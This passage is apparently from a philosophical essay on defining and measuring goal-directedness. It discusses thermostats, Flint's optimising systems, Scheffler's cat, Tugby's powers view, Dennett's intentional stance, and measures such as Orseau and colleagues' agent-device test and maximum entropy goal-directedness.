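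We can also work out how strongly the heater responds. Suppose it warms the room by an extra *g* degrees for every degree of shortfall, and call the remaining shortfall *x*. Then *x* = 6 − *gx*, so *x* = 6/(1 + *g*), and a shortfall of 0.5 means that *g* is 11. A stronger response would leave a smaller shortfall, but this heater can never remove it completely, because it provides no extra warmth when there is no shortfall.

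One successful test is not enough, since several variables may have stayed steady together. Now the experimenter closes the window and puts a lamp beside the thermostat, which on its own would warm only the air there by 3 degrees. The temperature at the thermostat rises by only 0.25 degrees, while the rest of the room cools by 2.75. The heater therefore controls the temperature at its sensor, and controls the temperature of the room only as long as the two change together, so the experimenter has to know what the subject can sense. *Why Do We Need Computational Models of Psychological Change and Recovery* lists this among the requirements of the test, along with a way for the subject to affect what it senses and disturbances that the experimenter can identify or manipulate.

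The test can change how we classify simple behaviour. When a doctor taps the tendon below the knee, the leg kicks, which looks like a fixed response to a stimulus. *Living Control Systems* reports that Richard Marken, another supporter of the theory, explains the kick differently. He says the tap stretches the thigh muscle, which contracts to resist the stretch. If he is right, the amount of stretch in the muscle is a controlled variable, and the kick is a by-product of keeping it steady.

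### Optimising systems

The heater test depends on separating the heater from the room. Alex Flint, who works on AI safety, proposed a definition that doesn't need this separation. He defines an optimising system as one that tends to move into a small set of arrangements, the target set, from anywhere in a larger set, the basin of attraction, even if something perturbs it on the way. For example, a sealed building site with builders, bricks and food inside is an optimising system. The materials can start in many arrangements, and they still end up as a house that matches the plan. If someone takes down a wall, the builders put it up again.

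Flint also discusses a program that finds the square root of 2. It starts with a guess, *x*, and repeatedly adjusts it to reduce (*x*² − 2)², which is zero when *x*² is 2. Each adjustment subtracts a small multiple of the slope, 4*x*(*x*² − 2). With a multiple of 0.05, a guess of 1 becomes 1.2, then 1.334, then 1.393, and so on towards 1.414. If someone overwrites the guess with 1.8 while the program is running, the next guess is 1.354 and the program still arrives at 1.414. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer after such interference. Guesses of −1 and 10 lie outside this basin. With the same multiple, −1 leads to −1.414, and 10 leads to guesses that grow in magnitude without limit.

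Flint compares optimising systems by their robustness, meaning how many kinds of perturbation they can absorb and how large those perturbations can be. He also asks how easily a tiny change would give a system a different target. Altering a few bits in a robot's memory might make it deliver a vase to a different room, but no change that small would make a ball settle somewhere else in a bowl.

### The ball in the bowl

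The ball reaches the bottom of the bowl from any point on the side, and returns there if someone pushes it. Flint accepts that this is an optimising system, though a weak one. It withstands changes to the ball's position and speed, but a barrier would stop the ball from reaching the bottom, and so would turning the ball into a cube. A robot built to get the ball to the bottom would lift it over the barrier. Flint excludes balls rolling about on a billiard table, which all come to rest in a different arrangement if someone moves one of them, and a satellite, which stays in whatever new orbit a push gives it.

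The ball also does very well on Lee and McShea's measures. It scores 1 for both persistence and plasticity, because it rolls straight down from any point on the side, while the bacteria scored about 0.04 for persistence. The ball's overshoot doesn't matter because the measures stop counting when something reaches its goal. We could avoid this result by treating gravity as a background force, like a wall, and correcting for it. Then *R* would be 1, because gravity takes any ball downhill, and the measure would be undefined. But the formula doesn't specify whether to treat gravity as background or as part of what directs the ball to its goal.

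The test for the controlled variable raises the same question. If we blow steadily on the ball, it comes to rest partway up the side, where we would expect from its weight, the slope and the force of the air. Nothing has reduced the expected effect, so the ball fails the test. But we included gravity and the slope when we worked out what to expect. Someone who counts them as the system's response would compare the ball with one on a flat table, which the same breeze would blow away, and would conclude that something controls the ball's position.

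Critics of Flint's definition pointed out that he had described what mathematicians call an attractor, a state or set of states into which a changing system settles. They thought the clause about perturbations added nothing, since a push that leaves the ball in the basin only gives it a new starting point. Flint agrees that the two ideas are very close. If they are the same, far too many things count as goal-directed. Heat in a metal bar, for example, spreads until the temperature is even, whatever the starting pattern, and it is hard to believe that the bar has a goal.

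The definition also leaves out systems that reach a result without correcting themselves on the way. A program that finds the minimum of (*x*² − 2)² by algebra, in a single calculation, would be an optimiser in the ordinary sense. But it makes no series of guesses that close in on the answer, and changing a number halfway through would ruin the result. The frog's strike at a fly is similar. Sommerhoff's definition handles both cases better because it requires the response to suit the circumstances but doesn't require correction on the way. If we replace the 2 in the problem with a 3, the program's answer changes accordingly.

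### Must the parts be independent?

Nagel denied that the ball has a goal. According to Lee and McShea, his reason was the lack of an internal mechanism with parts that respond to each other. Nagel's requirement that the parts be able to vary independently makes this more precise. At any given moment, the amount of water in the blood and the activity of the kidneys could in principle take any combination of values. For instance, a diseased kidney may remove little water while the blood is very dilute. If the two usually match, that is because of how the body is organised. In the bowl, however, the ball's position fixes the force that pulls it back, so the ball can't be high on the side with no force pulling it down.

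The condition also rules out the metal bar, because the temperature difference between neighbouring points fixes the flow of heat. It is harder to apply to simple machines. In a toilet cistern, a float on an arm closes the valve as the water rises. While the arm is intact, the water level fixes the valve's opening as strictly as the ball's position fixes the force on the ball. Nagel could reply that a plumber can unhook the arm and leave the cistern full with the valve open, but gravity can't be disconnected from the ball in this way.

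That is a real difference, but it concerns how the system is built. A computer could adjust magnets under a flat table so that an iron ball on it moves exactly as it would in a bowl. The two balls would respond identically to every push, but only the table has parts that can vary independently. Under Nagel's condition, one system could have a goal that the other lacks, and pushing the balls would not reveal which. We would have to interfere with the parts, for example by cutting a wire under the table.

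### A matter of degree

Lee and McShea think goal-directedness varies continuously with the system and its circumstances, whereas most twentieth-century philosophers treated it as something a system either has or lacks. On this view, the ball has a goal to a tiny degree and the robot to a much larger one. Flint also treats optimisation as a matter of degree.

This reply works only if the scale ranks systems sensibly, and a scale that gives the ball the maximum score and a bacterium 0.04 does not. Measuring the range of disturbances a system can handle is more promising. A ridge of putty stops the ball, while a mouse climbs over the ridge, goes round a wall, and follows the cheese if someone moves it.

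But that range isn't easy to measure. One of Flint's critics noted that we can make any system's basin as large as we like by describing the system with extra variables that its rules always reset to zero. A program that only reset a million numbers to zero would seem extraordinarily robust. To compare two systems fairly, we have to choose a list of disturbances beforehand, for reasons unrelated to which system we expect to do better. The ball will rank near the bottom on any list that includes barriers and moving targets. Someone who thinks the ball has no goal at all will still want a threshold below which a system doesn't count as goal-directed. Lee and McShea allow that there may be such a threshold, but they don't propose one.

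### Having something at stake

Other critics think that making the ball more robust would not make it goal-directed. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, argue that if goals are simply attractors, no system can ever fail, because whatever state it ends in is an attractor and so must have been its goal. Death would then be the primary goal of living things, since every organism ends up dead.

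Animals reach death from every starting point and by many routes. This is a good objection to identifying goals with attractors, but a definition that requires persistence can answer it, because animals do not compensate for things that would delay death. A starving mouse, for example, eats when someone offers it food.

In Barandiaran and Rama's own view, only systems that have to keep themselves going can fail. A living body, for example, constantly rebuilds the organisation it depends on. They extend this to behaviour, where habits support one another and together make up an animal's way of life. An action has a goal because of its place in this network of habits. It must begin in a way that depends on the goal, and the agent must be able to compensate for disturbances or change its strategy on the way. The outcome must also affect what the agent does next. After success it moves on to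 something else, and after failure it tries again differently or gives up.

Their example is someone at a party who wants ginger ale in a favourite glass. She finds none in the fridge or pantry, so she tries a shop and then a café. Once she has the drink, she looks for the glass. The ball, by contrast, does nothing further once it reaches the bottom, and it is no worse off if it gets stuck halfway.

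López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, make a similar complaint about theories of agency. They think returning to a stable state is too permissive a test, because a flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all do something similar. What counts as success for a thermostat depends on its user, whereas a cell's success depends on what keeps it alive. They define goal-directedness as maintenance biased towards viability, meaning roughly that the system tends to preserve the organisation it needs to keep existing.

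This excludes the ball, because returning to the bottom does nothing to keep the ball in existence. The flame is harder to exclude, because its heat vaporises the wax that feeds it, it recovers from a light breeze, and it goes out if it fails to recover. Barandiaran and Rama separate living things from simpler self-sustaining processes, such as whirlpools, because living things produce their own parts. So having something at stake is not enough unless the system also produces its own parts.

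I also doubt that a system must have something to lose to be goal-directed. A guided missile destroys itself when it hits its target. On Barandiaran and Rama's view it has no goal of its own, since its failures matter only to the people who launched it. That may describe the difference between missiles and falcons well. But a pilot trying to evade the missile needs to know what it will do when he turns, and the answer does not depend on whether the missile has anything to lose.

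### Where the system ends

All these proposals assume we know what the system is. Samengo (2017), in *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior*, shows how much can depend on this, using Maxwell's demon, an imaginary creature from physics. Gas fills two chambers connected by a small door. The demon opens the door to molecules coming from the right and closes it to molecules coming from the left, until all the gas is on the left.

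If there are only three molecules and each can start on either side, there are eight possible starting arrangements, and all eight end with the three molecules on the left. Samengo thinks it is fairly accurate to describe the gas, taken as the whole system, as wanting to shrink. But the demon has to record where the molecules were in order to work the door, and it cannot erase the records without using energy. If the system includes the demon, the eight starting arrangements lead to eight different final states, each with the gas on the left but a different record in the demon's memory. Samengo holds that a system pursues a goal only if its entropy falls, which here means that the number of states it might be in falls. By that standard the gas has a goal, but the combined system of gas and demon does not.

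The same thing happens with the ball, which settles at the bottom because friction turns its motion into heat. If we track only the ball, every starting point leads to the same end state. The end states all differ if we also track every molecule in the bowl and the air, because each starting point leaves a slightly different pattern of heat. This is awkward for Flint, who wants to study closed systems that contain everything relevant. One critic objected that no closed system really moves into a smaller set of states. Flint can let energy in from outside, but then heat must also be able to leave, or we must agree to ignore it.

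Samengo concludes that observers create agents by choosing where to draw the boundary. That goes too far, because disturbances can show that a boundary is in the wrong place. She remarks herself that describing the gas as purposeful would become less accurate if the demon sometimes stopped working. If the demon left the door open during that time, the gas would spread back into both chambers and nothing in the gas would prevent it, so the compensation must have come from the demon.

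If we move the ball to a flat table, it has no tendency to go anywhere in particular, whereas a mouse moved from a corridor to a maze still looks for the cheese. The bowl and gravity compensated for the push, so the ball alone does not pass. The ball, the bowl and the Earth together do return to the same arrangement after a push. A defender of the behavioural account can follow Flint and call this larger system goal-directed to a very slight degree, or can adopt Nagel's condition and let the verdict depend partly on how the system is built.

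## Can the definition handle goals that are never reached?

In its simplest form, the behavioural account identifies a system's goal by the outcome it reaches, so goals that are never reached are awkward for it. A missile that follows a decoy flare still has the goal of hitting the aircraft. Some machines overshoot their target every time and never settle on it, and a chemist can spend years looking for an element that doesn't exist. Lowell Nissen, a philosopher whose criticisms Tugby takes up, called theories like Braithwaite's "trial and success" theories.

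### The cat at the mousehole

Israel Scheffler gave the best-known example of an unreached goal in *The Anatomy of Inquiry* (1963). A cat crouches in front of a mousehole, and nothing comes out. Most people would say the cat is trying to catch a mouse, but if having a goal requires reaching it, the cat has no such goal. If we drop the requirement, we need another way to identify the cat's goal. The crouching isn't enough, because it fits the goal of catching a bird as well as the goal of catching a mouse. Scheffler called this the "difficulty of multiple goals".

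Tugby's *Teleology* adds another example. His baby son must sometimes have cried at night while both parents slept through it. The parents can't know whether the baby wanted milk, a cuddle or someone to play with. And if a goal is just a pattern in what happened, and what happened fits all three goals equally well, then there is no fact about which one was the baby's. Tugby thinks there should be such a fact. The behavioural account can't appeal to the baby's intention to settle the matter, any more than it could appeal to a designer's.

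### What the cat would have done

The obvious repair is to define the goal by what would have happened. If a mouse had come out of the hole, the cat would have caught it, chasing it first if it ran. On this version, the cat is trying to catch a mouse because that conditional is true, whether or not a mouse ever appears. Sommerhoff's definition needs little change because it already covers possible variation.

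Tugby compares this repair with the older project of analysing dispositions. A disposition is a property, such as fragility or solubility, that we describe by saying what a thing does in certain circumstances. On the simplest analysis, a glass is fragile if and only if it would break if someone struck it. The analysis of the cat's goal has the same form, with the mouse's appearance replacing the blow and its capture replacing the breakage. From the 1990s onwards, philosophers found several kinds of counterexample to the simple analysis. Tugby noticed that critics of Nagel and Braithwaite had already described similar cases about goals.

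C. B. Martin imagined a live wire connected to a machine that cuts the power the instant anything touches the wire. The wire is live, but no current would flow if a conductor touched it. He called the machine an "electro-fink", and philosophers now use "fink" for anything that removes a disposition as soon as someone tests for it. Suppose the cat's owner would put down some salmon the moment a mouse appeared, and the cat would forget the mouse. Then it is false that the cat would have caught the mouse, although it was waiting for one. Nissen had described a similar case in 1981, in which a person really wants to unlock a door but would give up on seeing how formidable the lock was.

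In other cases the disposition remains during the test, but something outside blocks its effect. A pile of uranium above a certain mass has the disposition to undergo a chain reaction, but boron rods can prevent the reaction by absorbing the radiation, without changing the uranium. Philosophers call the rods an "antidote". Tugby gives the parallel case of a bird of prey whose victims cast strange shadows that disorientate it, so that it strikes slightly off target and only wounds them. The bird is trying to kill, even though it wouldn't kill any animal it attacked in these conditions.

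The analysis can also imply that things have dispositions they lack. David Lewis imagined a polystyrene dish that isn't fragile but makes a noise when struck, which a man nearby hates so much that he would tear the dish apart. The dish would break if struck, so it mimics fragility. The philosopher Douglas Ehring described a bird of prey that regularly wounds its prey without killing it, and Tugby treats this as mimicry of a goal. The bird would wound whatever it attacked, so the analysis implies that it has the goal of wounding. Scheffler's cat, crouching at the mousehole, would go after a bowl of cream if one appeared, so the analysis implies that it already has the goal of getting cream.

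### How good are the mimics?

The mimicry cases are somewhat less convincing if we test for persistence instead of only asking what usually happens. Suppose we give the bird a sickly animal that its usual strike would kill. If the bird's goal is to wound without killing, the animal's weakness is a disturbance, because the bird must strike more gently to reach that goal. A bird that was trying to kill would strike as usual and eat the animal, so an experimenter can tell the two goals apart. If the bird softened its strike for weak animals of every kind, it would be hard to believe that it was trying to kill.

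We can treat the cream in the same way. The cat moves if the smell of mice starts to come from another hole, but stays where it is if someone finishes the cream in the kitchen. Its crouching therefore depends on conditions that matter for catching mice, not on those that matter for getting cream. The sight of cream would give the cat a new goal, but it doesn't have that goal yet. *Teleology* makes a similar distinction with a benevolent doctor, who has the physical abilities needed for murder and might use them after some radical change of character, but does not have murder as a goal now.

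These tests don't require a mouse to come out of the hole, so they also partly answer Scheffler's original problem. But they can't distinguish every pair of goals. A cat waiting for a mouse and a cat waiting for any small animal would both move to the new hole, and we would have to send out a vole to tell them apart.

### Ruling out interference

The salmon and the shadows seem to be interference, which a careful definition should exclude. Woodfield's proviso that there be no obstacles is empty if an obstacle is anything that prevents the outcome. *Teleology* considers two less crude provisos, using another of Scheffler's examples, a dog shut in a cave and pawing at the door. The dog is trying to get out, but if there were a deep freeze outside, it would feel the cold on its nose when the door opened and stay in.

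We could say that the dog would leave if the door opened and its goal did not change. This gives the right answer, but it uses the word "goal" to define having a goal. Or we could say that the dog would leave if the door opened in ideal conditions. Nobody could list all the ideal conditions, so we need a rule for which ones count, and the rule seems to depend on what the dog wants. A freeze is an interference for a dog that wants to run about in a warm field, but ideal for one that wants to roll in snow.

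We can avoid the circularity, as we did with ranges of disturbances, by naming the conditions in physical terms before the test, for example an outdoor temperature between 5 and 25 degrees and no food within ten metres. But then we no longer have a definition, because a dog that is trying to get out may still fail under those conditions for some reason we did not foresee, such as a bear outside the door.

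### Holding the cat's state fixed

Lewis proposed a different remedy for finks in an analysis published in 1997. He noted that finks usually work by changing something inside the object, so he required that this part stay the same. On his analysis, a thing is disposed to respond to a stimulus in a certain way if it has an intrinsic property that, together with the stimulus, would cause the response as long as the thing kept that property for long enough. An intrinsic property is one that a thing has regardless of its surroundings, such as its molecular structure. Martin's wire has the disposition, because current would flow if the wire kept its present electrical state.

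On Tugby's corresponding analysis, the cat is trying to catch a mouse if it would catch one that appeared, provided it kept certain psychological and physical properties throughout the hunt. This deals with the salmon case, because a cat that kept those properties would not lose interest.

It is hard to say which properties to hold fixed. If we choose "wanting a mouse", we have assumed what we meant to explain. If we hold the cat's entire brain state fixed, it can't chase anything, because persistence involves continual change inside the animal. We need the part of its state that stays the same throughout an ordinary hunt while the rest adjusts. An engineer could probably identify that part in a missile, but finding it in a cat or a large neural network would be a research project, and the behavioural account would lose the advantage of needing only behaviour. Lewis's condition also doesn't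 help with antidotes, since the shadows leave the bird unchanged and it still misses.

### Requiring success often enough

David Manley and Ryan Wasserman suggested in 2008 that something has a disposition if it would give the response in a suitable proportion of the cases where the stimulus occurs. By this account, the cat is trying to catch a mouse if it would catch one in enough of the cases where a mouse came out. These cases include fast and slow mice, daylight and darkness, and a few in which the owner brings salmon, but those few no longer affect whether the cat counts as trying. The idea also suits the view that goal-directedness is a matter of degree, because the proportion can vary.

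A fixed threshold for how often the outcome must occur would be a mistake, because a weak chess player who loses nineteen games in twenty is trying to win all of them. It is better to ask how much more often the outcome occurs than it would by chance, as Lee and McShea did for moves towards a goal. One win in twenty is well above chance if someone who moved pieces at random would never win.

We also have to decide which cases to count. If we count only cases with the shadows, the bird kills in none of them, but if we include valleys without shadows, it may kill in most. Tugby notes that the philosopher Barbara Vetter has raised a worry about triviality against Manley and Wasserman's account. Triviality can return, for example, if we call a proportion "suitable" because it gives the answer we wanted, since we would then learn nothing about the cat. We have to choose the cases and the threshold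 for independent reasons, and different choices will suit different purposes.

### Goal-directedness as a power

Tugby thinks counterfactual analyses have failed often enough to justify trying something else, though he does not claim to have proved that a satisfactory one is impossible. He follows philosophers who gave up trying to analyse dispositions after the same kind of failure. They hold that dispositions, or "powers", are basic features of things. On this view, a salt crystal that never gets wet is still soluble, because it has a real property whose nature is to produce dissolving. The crystal would dissolve in water because it is soluble, and its solubility does not consist in the fact that it would dissolve.

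Tugby proposes that a system's goal-directedness is a power of this sort, one that works in a plastic and persistent way. The cat has a power directed towards catching mice, so catching a mouse is its goal even if it waits all night and catches nothing. The salmon and the shadows stop this power from having its usual effect, as the boron rods do with the uranium's power, and nobody expects a power to have its effect every time.

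The proposal also explains what makes it true that the cat would chase a mouse, which the counterfactual version leaves open. If the cat's goal makes it true, then the goal can't consist in the counterfactual. But a defender of the behavioural account can reply that the arrangement of the cat's brain and muscles makes it true, just as a missile's circuits determine how it would turn, and that we can describe this arrangement without mentioning goals.

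The philosopher Alexander Bird makes a related objection in his 2025 review of *Teleology*. One explanation of why the Earth attracts the Moon is that it has a power to attract other masses. Someone who doesn't believe in powers can say instead that the Earth has a certain mass, which is not directed at anything, and that a law of nature connects mass with attraction. Both explanations account for everything that actually happens. If the same is true of powers in general, ordinary properties and laws would explain goal failure equally well, so it gives us no reason to accept goals as basic features of the world.

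Bird also doubts that interference accounts for every failure. He imagines two thermostats with identical mechanisms. The printed numbers on the first have slipped, so when its user sets it to 20 degrees, the room reaches 18. The second thermostat's user sets it to 18, and that room also reaches 18. The devices have the same powers and nothing has interfered with either, yet only the first has failed. Bird suspects that a thermostat gets its goal from the people who design and use it. A defender of the behavioural account can reply that both mechanisms have the goal of 18 degrees, and that the first user, who wanted 20, is the one who failed. This description is reasonable if we want to predict what the thermostat will do when someone opens a window.

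Powers are not visible, which is the larger problem for anyone trying to find out what a system's goal is. We would have to run the same trials as before to discover that a cat has a power for catching mice. Tugby draws on Nick Kroll's account, in which a process directed at an end would reach it if it weren't interrupted. This is close to Woodfield's proviso about obstacles. Tugby can use Kroll's account without circularity because he isn't trying to define goals in other terms, but an experimenter still has to decide what counts as an interruption.

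### Mistakes

Some failures come from the way a system detects what it is responding to. Hill, Oderberg and colleagues (2025), in *Mistakes in action*, take blood clotting as their main example. Platelets, the cell fragments that start a clot, detect injury indirectly, through receptors for a short sequence of amino acids on collagen, a protein that touches the blood when a vessel tears. Hill and colleagues call such a sequence a "marker", meaning something distinct from the event that calls for action but reliably associated with it. Animals also stop eating in response to markers. Nutrients take hours to reach the tissues, so an animal that kept eating until they arrived would eat far too much. The stretching of the stomach is one marker that stops it sooner.

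The system makes a mistake when the marker occurs without the event. Platelets can meet the same sequence on a fatty deposit in an uninjured artery and form a clot that may block the artery. In experiments, toads approached dummy rectangles that moved lengthwise, as a worm does, although there was no food.

Hill and colleagues conclude that correctness is part of goal-directedness: any goal-directed action can be right or wrong, well timed or too late. They use this to answer an objection that Mohan Matthen and Edwin Levy raised against Nagel in 1984. In autoimmune disease, the immune system turns its usual mechanisms on the body's own cells, so Nagel's account seems to imply that its goal is to destroy the body. Hill and colleagues reply that the goal is still to destroy infections, but the attack is misdirected because the immune system can't distinguish the markers on the body's cells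 from those of an infection.

A behavioural test supports half of this reply. If we could remove the marker from the body's cells, the immune system would leave them alone, so it doesn't persist in destroying the body. But it would also ignore an infection that lacked the marker. Over the widest range of conditions, it persists in destroying whatever carries the marker, just as the heater in the previous section controlled the temperature at its own sensor. It persists in destroying infections only over the narrower range in which infections alone carry the marker. To call the autoimmune attack a mistake, we have to treat that narrower range as the standard.

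Hill and colleagues take their standard from effective action in the organism's environment, and they assume from the start that organisms have survival goals. This is a sensible starting point for biologists, but their account therefore relies on goals without explaining what it is to have one.

When a system corrects itself, the behavioural account can supply its own standard for what counts as a mistake. The roundworm *C. elegans* feeds on bacteria, and some harmful bacteria smell like food. Over a few minutes the worm follows the odour towards them, but over a longer period it learns from experience to avoid the odour, which keeps it away from the harmful bacteria. We can call the first approach a mistake because the worm's later behaviour compensates for it. This standard won't cover platelets, because they do not learn from a blocked artery.

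### Which failures spoil a measurement?

A strict definition fails if it has a single counterexample, however contrived. One counterexample has less effect on a measurement over a stated range of conditions. Suppose an experimenter pulls a toy mouse out of the hole a hundred times, and the cat catches it in 80 trials. A cat dozing there only because the floor was warm would end up with the toy in its paws 10 times. If we correct for chance as Lee and McShea did, the waiting cat scores (0.8 − 0.1)/(1 − 0.1), or 0.78. If the owner brings salmon in five of the trials that the cat would otherwise have won, the score falls only to 0.72, although one such trial is enough to refute the simple counterfactual analysis.

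It would be different if the owner brought salmon every time the toy appeared. The cat would score nothing, and repeating the test would not help, because the test itself would be removing the goal. The experimenter has to notice this and find a test that leaves the goal in place, such as moving the smell of mice to another hole. Similarly, Nissen's man at the door gives up whenever he sees the lock, so we can learn that he wants to unlock it only from what he does before he reaches the door.

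Shadows throughout the valley also reduce the bird's score for killing to zero. The score is accurate for that valley, but it doesn't show that the bird wasn't trying to kill. Trials in open country would show that it was. If the bird misses because of its own poor eyesight, we could try slower or larger prey, but it may not succeed under any conditions. It is then much harder to tell whether the bird lacks the ability or the goal, and the same problem arises in tests of language models.

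Mimicry can do more damage, because it produces a high score for the wrong goal. A thousand attacks on healthy animals would make wounding look like the bird's aim, and the large sample would only make us more confident in the mistake. One well-chosen trial with a sickly animal would be more informative. The remedy is to include conditions that distinguish the rival outcomes, but this works only for rivals the experimenter has thought of.

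Impossible goals are the hardest case for both accounts. Ehring imagined a man called Smith who is trying to accelerate a spaceship beyond the speed of light. He can't succeed under any conditions, so there are no successes to count. We could measure his progress instead, since he does keep going faster, but a man who only wanted to go as fast as possible would behave in the same way. The chemist searching for a non-existent element doesn't even make measurable progress. Tugby's theory also has trouble here, because it seems odd to say that Smith has a power to do what nothing can do. *Teleology* suggests that the power might be directed towards an abstract property that exists although nothing could ever have it, or that intentional action might need a separate theory. The first suggestion requires a good deal of metaphysics, and the second means that no single account would cover both people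 and missiles. It may be simpler to say, as the representational account does, that Smith has an internal state that stands for travelling faster than light.

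## What does the intentional account offer instead?

The intentional account can easily describe Smith, who is trying to accelerate a spaceship beyond the speed of light, because it can mention his beliefs. He wants to go faster than light and believes that a better engine would do it. From this we can predict that he will keep building engines, but will give up if a physicist convinces him that no engine could be good enough. A man who only wanted to go as fast as possible would carry on after talking to the physicist. The account can therefore tell the two men apart, although neither ever exceeds the speed of light.

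### Dennett's intentional stance

Dennett described several "stances" for predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, we use the laws of physics and what we know about the thing's physical makeup. From the design stance, we assume that it will work as its designer intended, which is how most people predict that an alarm clock will ring. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to want and believe in its situation, and predict that it will act sensibly on those desires and beliefs. Someone playing against a chess program can't follow the currents in its circuits, but she can predict that it will take her queen if she leaves it undefended.

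Dennett meant this literally. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini quote his 1981 claim that a system whose behaviour this strategy predicts well "is in the fullest sense of the word a believer". In "Real Patterns" (1991), he explained what makes such claims true. Data contain a real pattern if some description of them is shorter than a list of every item. Suppose a mouse makes a thousand runs along its corridor, and we know where the cheese was each time. We could list a thousand directions, or write "towards the cheese, except on these twelve runs". The shorter description is available whether or not anyone has thought of it. A physicist who predicted every movement of the mouse's muscles without noticing this pattern would have missed something about the mouse.

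Dennett also accepted that two interpreters might find different patterns in the same behaviour, each with its own exceptions, and that there might be no further fact that makes one of them right. A mouse's behaviour may therefore leave open which of two goals the mouse has, although an interpreter can't give a stone a goal just by choosing to see it as having one.

### Agents and devices

In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) proposed a formula for when a system's behaviour calls for the intentional stance, something Dennett had not given. They call a system a device when we describe it by how its outputs depend on its inputs, and an agent when we describe it by the goal it pursues. We can describe any system either way, so they ask which description better explains its behaviour.

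They start with three of Dennett's examples. Newton's laws predict a falling stone's whole path directly, whereas if we say the stone "wants to reach the ground", we still have to explain why it follows a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. The policy network of AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game go, is at the other extreme from the stone. A mechanical description of it consists mostly of a huge list of weights, whereas "it wants to win at go" is short.

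This approach classifies the ball in the bowl as a device, because talk of goals adds nothing to a physical description of it. "It rolls downhill and friction slows it" is as simple as "it wants to reach the bottom", and also predicts how far the ball will overshoot. We don't have to ask, as Nagel did, whether its parts can vary independently.

Orseau and colleagues turn the comparison into a number. They start with even odds that a system is an agent or a device, calculate how probable each hypothesis makes the observed behaviour, and update the odds by Bayes' rule. The calculation averages over a set of possible goals for the agent and a set of possible devices. In their experiments, a triangle moved around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The agent hypothesis was that the triangle was heading for one of the balloons and would usually take a best step towards it. Under the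 device hypothesis, its next move depended only on its last move and the contents of the cell in front of it, which still allows about 280 trillion deterministic rules.

When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the device hypothesis fitted over 200 million times better than the agent hypothesis. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the agent hypothesis fitted about 940 times better. The agent hypothesis also fitted much better when the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, because the balloon was so hard to reach that getting there was stronger evidence for agency than the detours were against it. A triangle that turned whenever it met a wall counted as a device, although it could also be described as wanting to avoid walls. A hundred random moves fitted neither hypothesis well, and left a 92 per cent probability that the triangle was a device.

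In another trial the triangle headed for one balloon and then changed course for another. The device hypothesis did better if agents had to keep the same goal throughout, but the agent hypothesis did far better if they could occasionally switch. So the result can depend on which agents the investigator thought to include.

The answer also depends on which devices are included. If they include every possible computer program, one of them will be a planner with a goal written into it that behaves exactly like the agent. The advantage of the agent hypothesis is then limited to a fixed amount, set by the length of the planner. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalising devices that need a lot of computation. But then everything may look like an agent, so they propose penalising complicated goals more heavily too. They accept that the answer depends on the observer's knowledge and computing power.

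### A goal for every policy

In those experiments, the investigators assumed that the triangle knew its surroundings. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) allow an observer to attribute beliefs as well as goals. The observer imagines an environment that receives the system's actions, sends back observations, and has moments of success, which the system may be unable to detect. If the system's policy maximises the chance of at least one success, the observer may say that the system believes it is in that environment and wants that success. The imagined environment need not resemble the real one, so we could attribute to Smith the belief that the universe has no speed limit.

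McGregor and colleagues report that every deterministic policy is the single best policy for some imagined environment. We can always imagine an environment in which the system permanently loses any chance of success as soon as it departs from its actual behaviour. The twitching mouse, for example, might believe that its only chance of happiness depends on twitching exactly as it does. They call the result "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'", because it means that being optimal for some goal can't distinguish agents from everything else.

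The framework does include a rule for how attributed beliefs should change. Suppose a sailor sends a distress call and can't tell whether anyone received it, though there is a 90 per cent chance that someone did. A second call would get through only on channel A if the first was received, and only on channel B if it wasn't. She wants at least one call to get through, so she should use B, because the second call matters only if the first one failed. An observer who inferred her beliefs from her behaviour alone could describe her as certain that the first call had failed. McGregor and colleagues prove that an observer may always update a system's attributed beliefs in this way, as if the system had learned that it had not yet succeeded, and they call this "value-laden filtering".

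But the framework permits many attributions and provides no way to tell which of them is a good one. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out Dennett's idea that the intentional stance is much more productive for some systems than for others. They suspect the explanation has to do with limits on memory and computation.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues avoid the trivial result by choosing in advance which variables a goal may concern. If the utility function can depend only on whether the mouse gets the cheese, twitching for its own sake cannot be a goal. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is how much better than chance we can predict a policy by assuming it pursues a given utility function.

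We need a model of how something pursuing that function would behave, and it should allow for mistakes, because incompetent agents have goals too. For each level of expected utility that some policy could achieve, MacDermott and colleagues take the most random policy that achieves it. (They measure randomness by entropy, hence the name.) Such a policy assumes nothing about the agent except how well it does. MEG is the score of whichever of these policies best predicts the actual one, *π*:

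MEG = max over *π*\* of E[ Σ ( log *π*\*(*d*) − log(1/*n*) ) ]

*π*\* ranges over the most random policies, *π*\*(*d*) is the probability that *π*\* gives to the agent's actual move *d* in its situation, and *n* is the number of moves available. The sum covers all the agent's decisions, and E is the average over what happens when the agent follows *π*. The logarithms are natural, so the unit is the nat.

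For a single decision, the most random policy chooses each move with probability proportional to exp(*βu*), where *u* is the move's expected utility. The number *β* represents how rational the agent is. An agent with *β* = 0 moves at random, and one with infinite *β* always makes the best move.

Suppose the mouse goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, with a utility of +1 for getting it and −1 for missing it. The model moves towards the cheese with probability *e*^*β*/(*e*^*β* + *e*^−*β*), which is 0.8 when *β* is log 2. The average log probability of the mouse's moves is then 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2, or −0.50. Guessing at random would give log 0.5, or −0.69, so MEG is the difference, 0.19 nats. For a mouse that always goes to the cheese, the best model predicts every move with certainty, and MEG is 0 − (−0.69), or 0.69 nats. This model gives each move twice the probability that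 chance would, and ten moves in a row about a thousand times the probability, which is why ten successes in a row are so convincing.

The scale of the utility function doesn't affect MEG, because doubling the utilities halves the best value of *β*. MEG also doesn't depend on whether the system seeks or avoids an outcome. A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would score 0.69 too, because we could predict its behaviour perfectly by supposing that it cares about cheese. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give such avoidance a negative score.

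The algorithm finds *β* by repeated adjustment:

1. Start with any value of *β* and work out how the model would behave.
2. Subtract the model's expected utility from the agent's.
3. Change *β* by a multiple of the difference, and repeat until the difference is close to zero.

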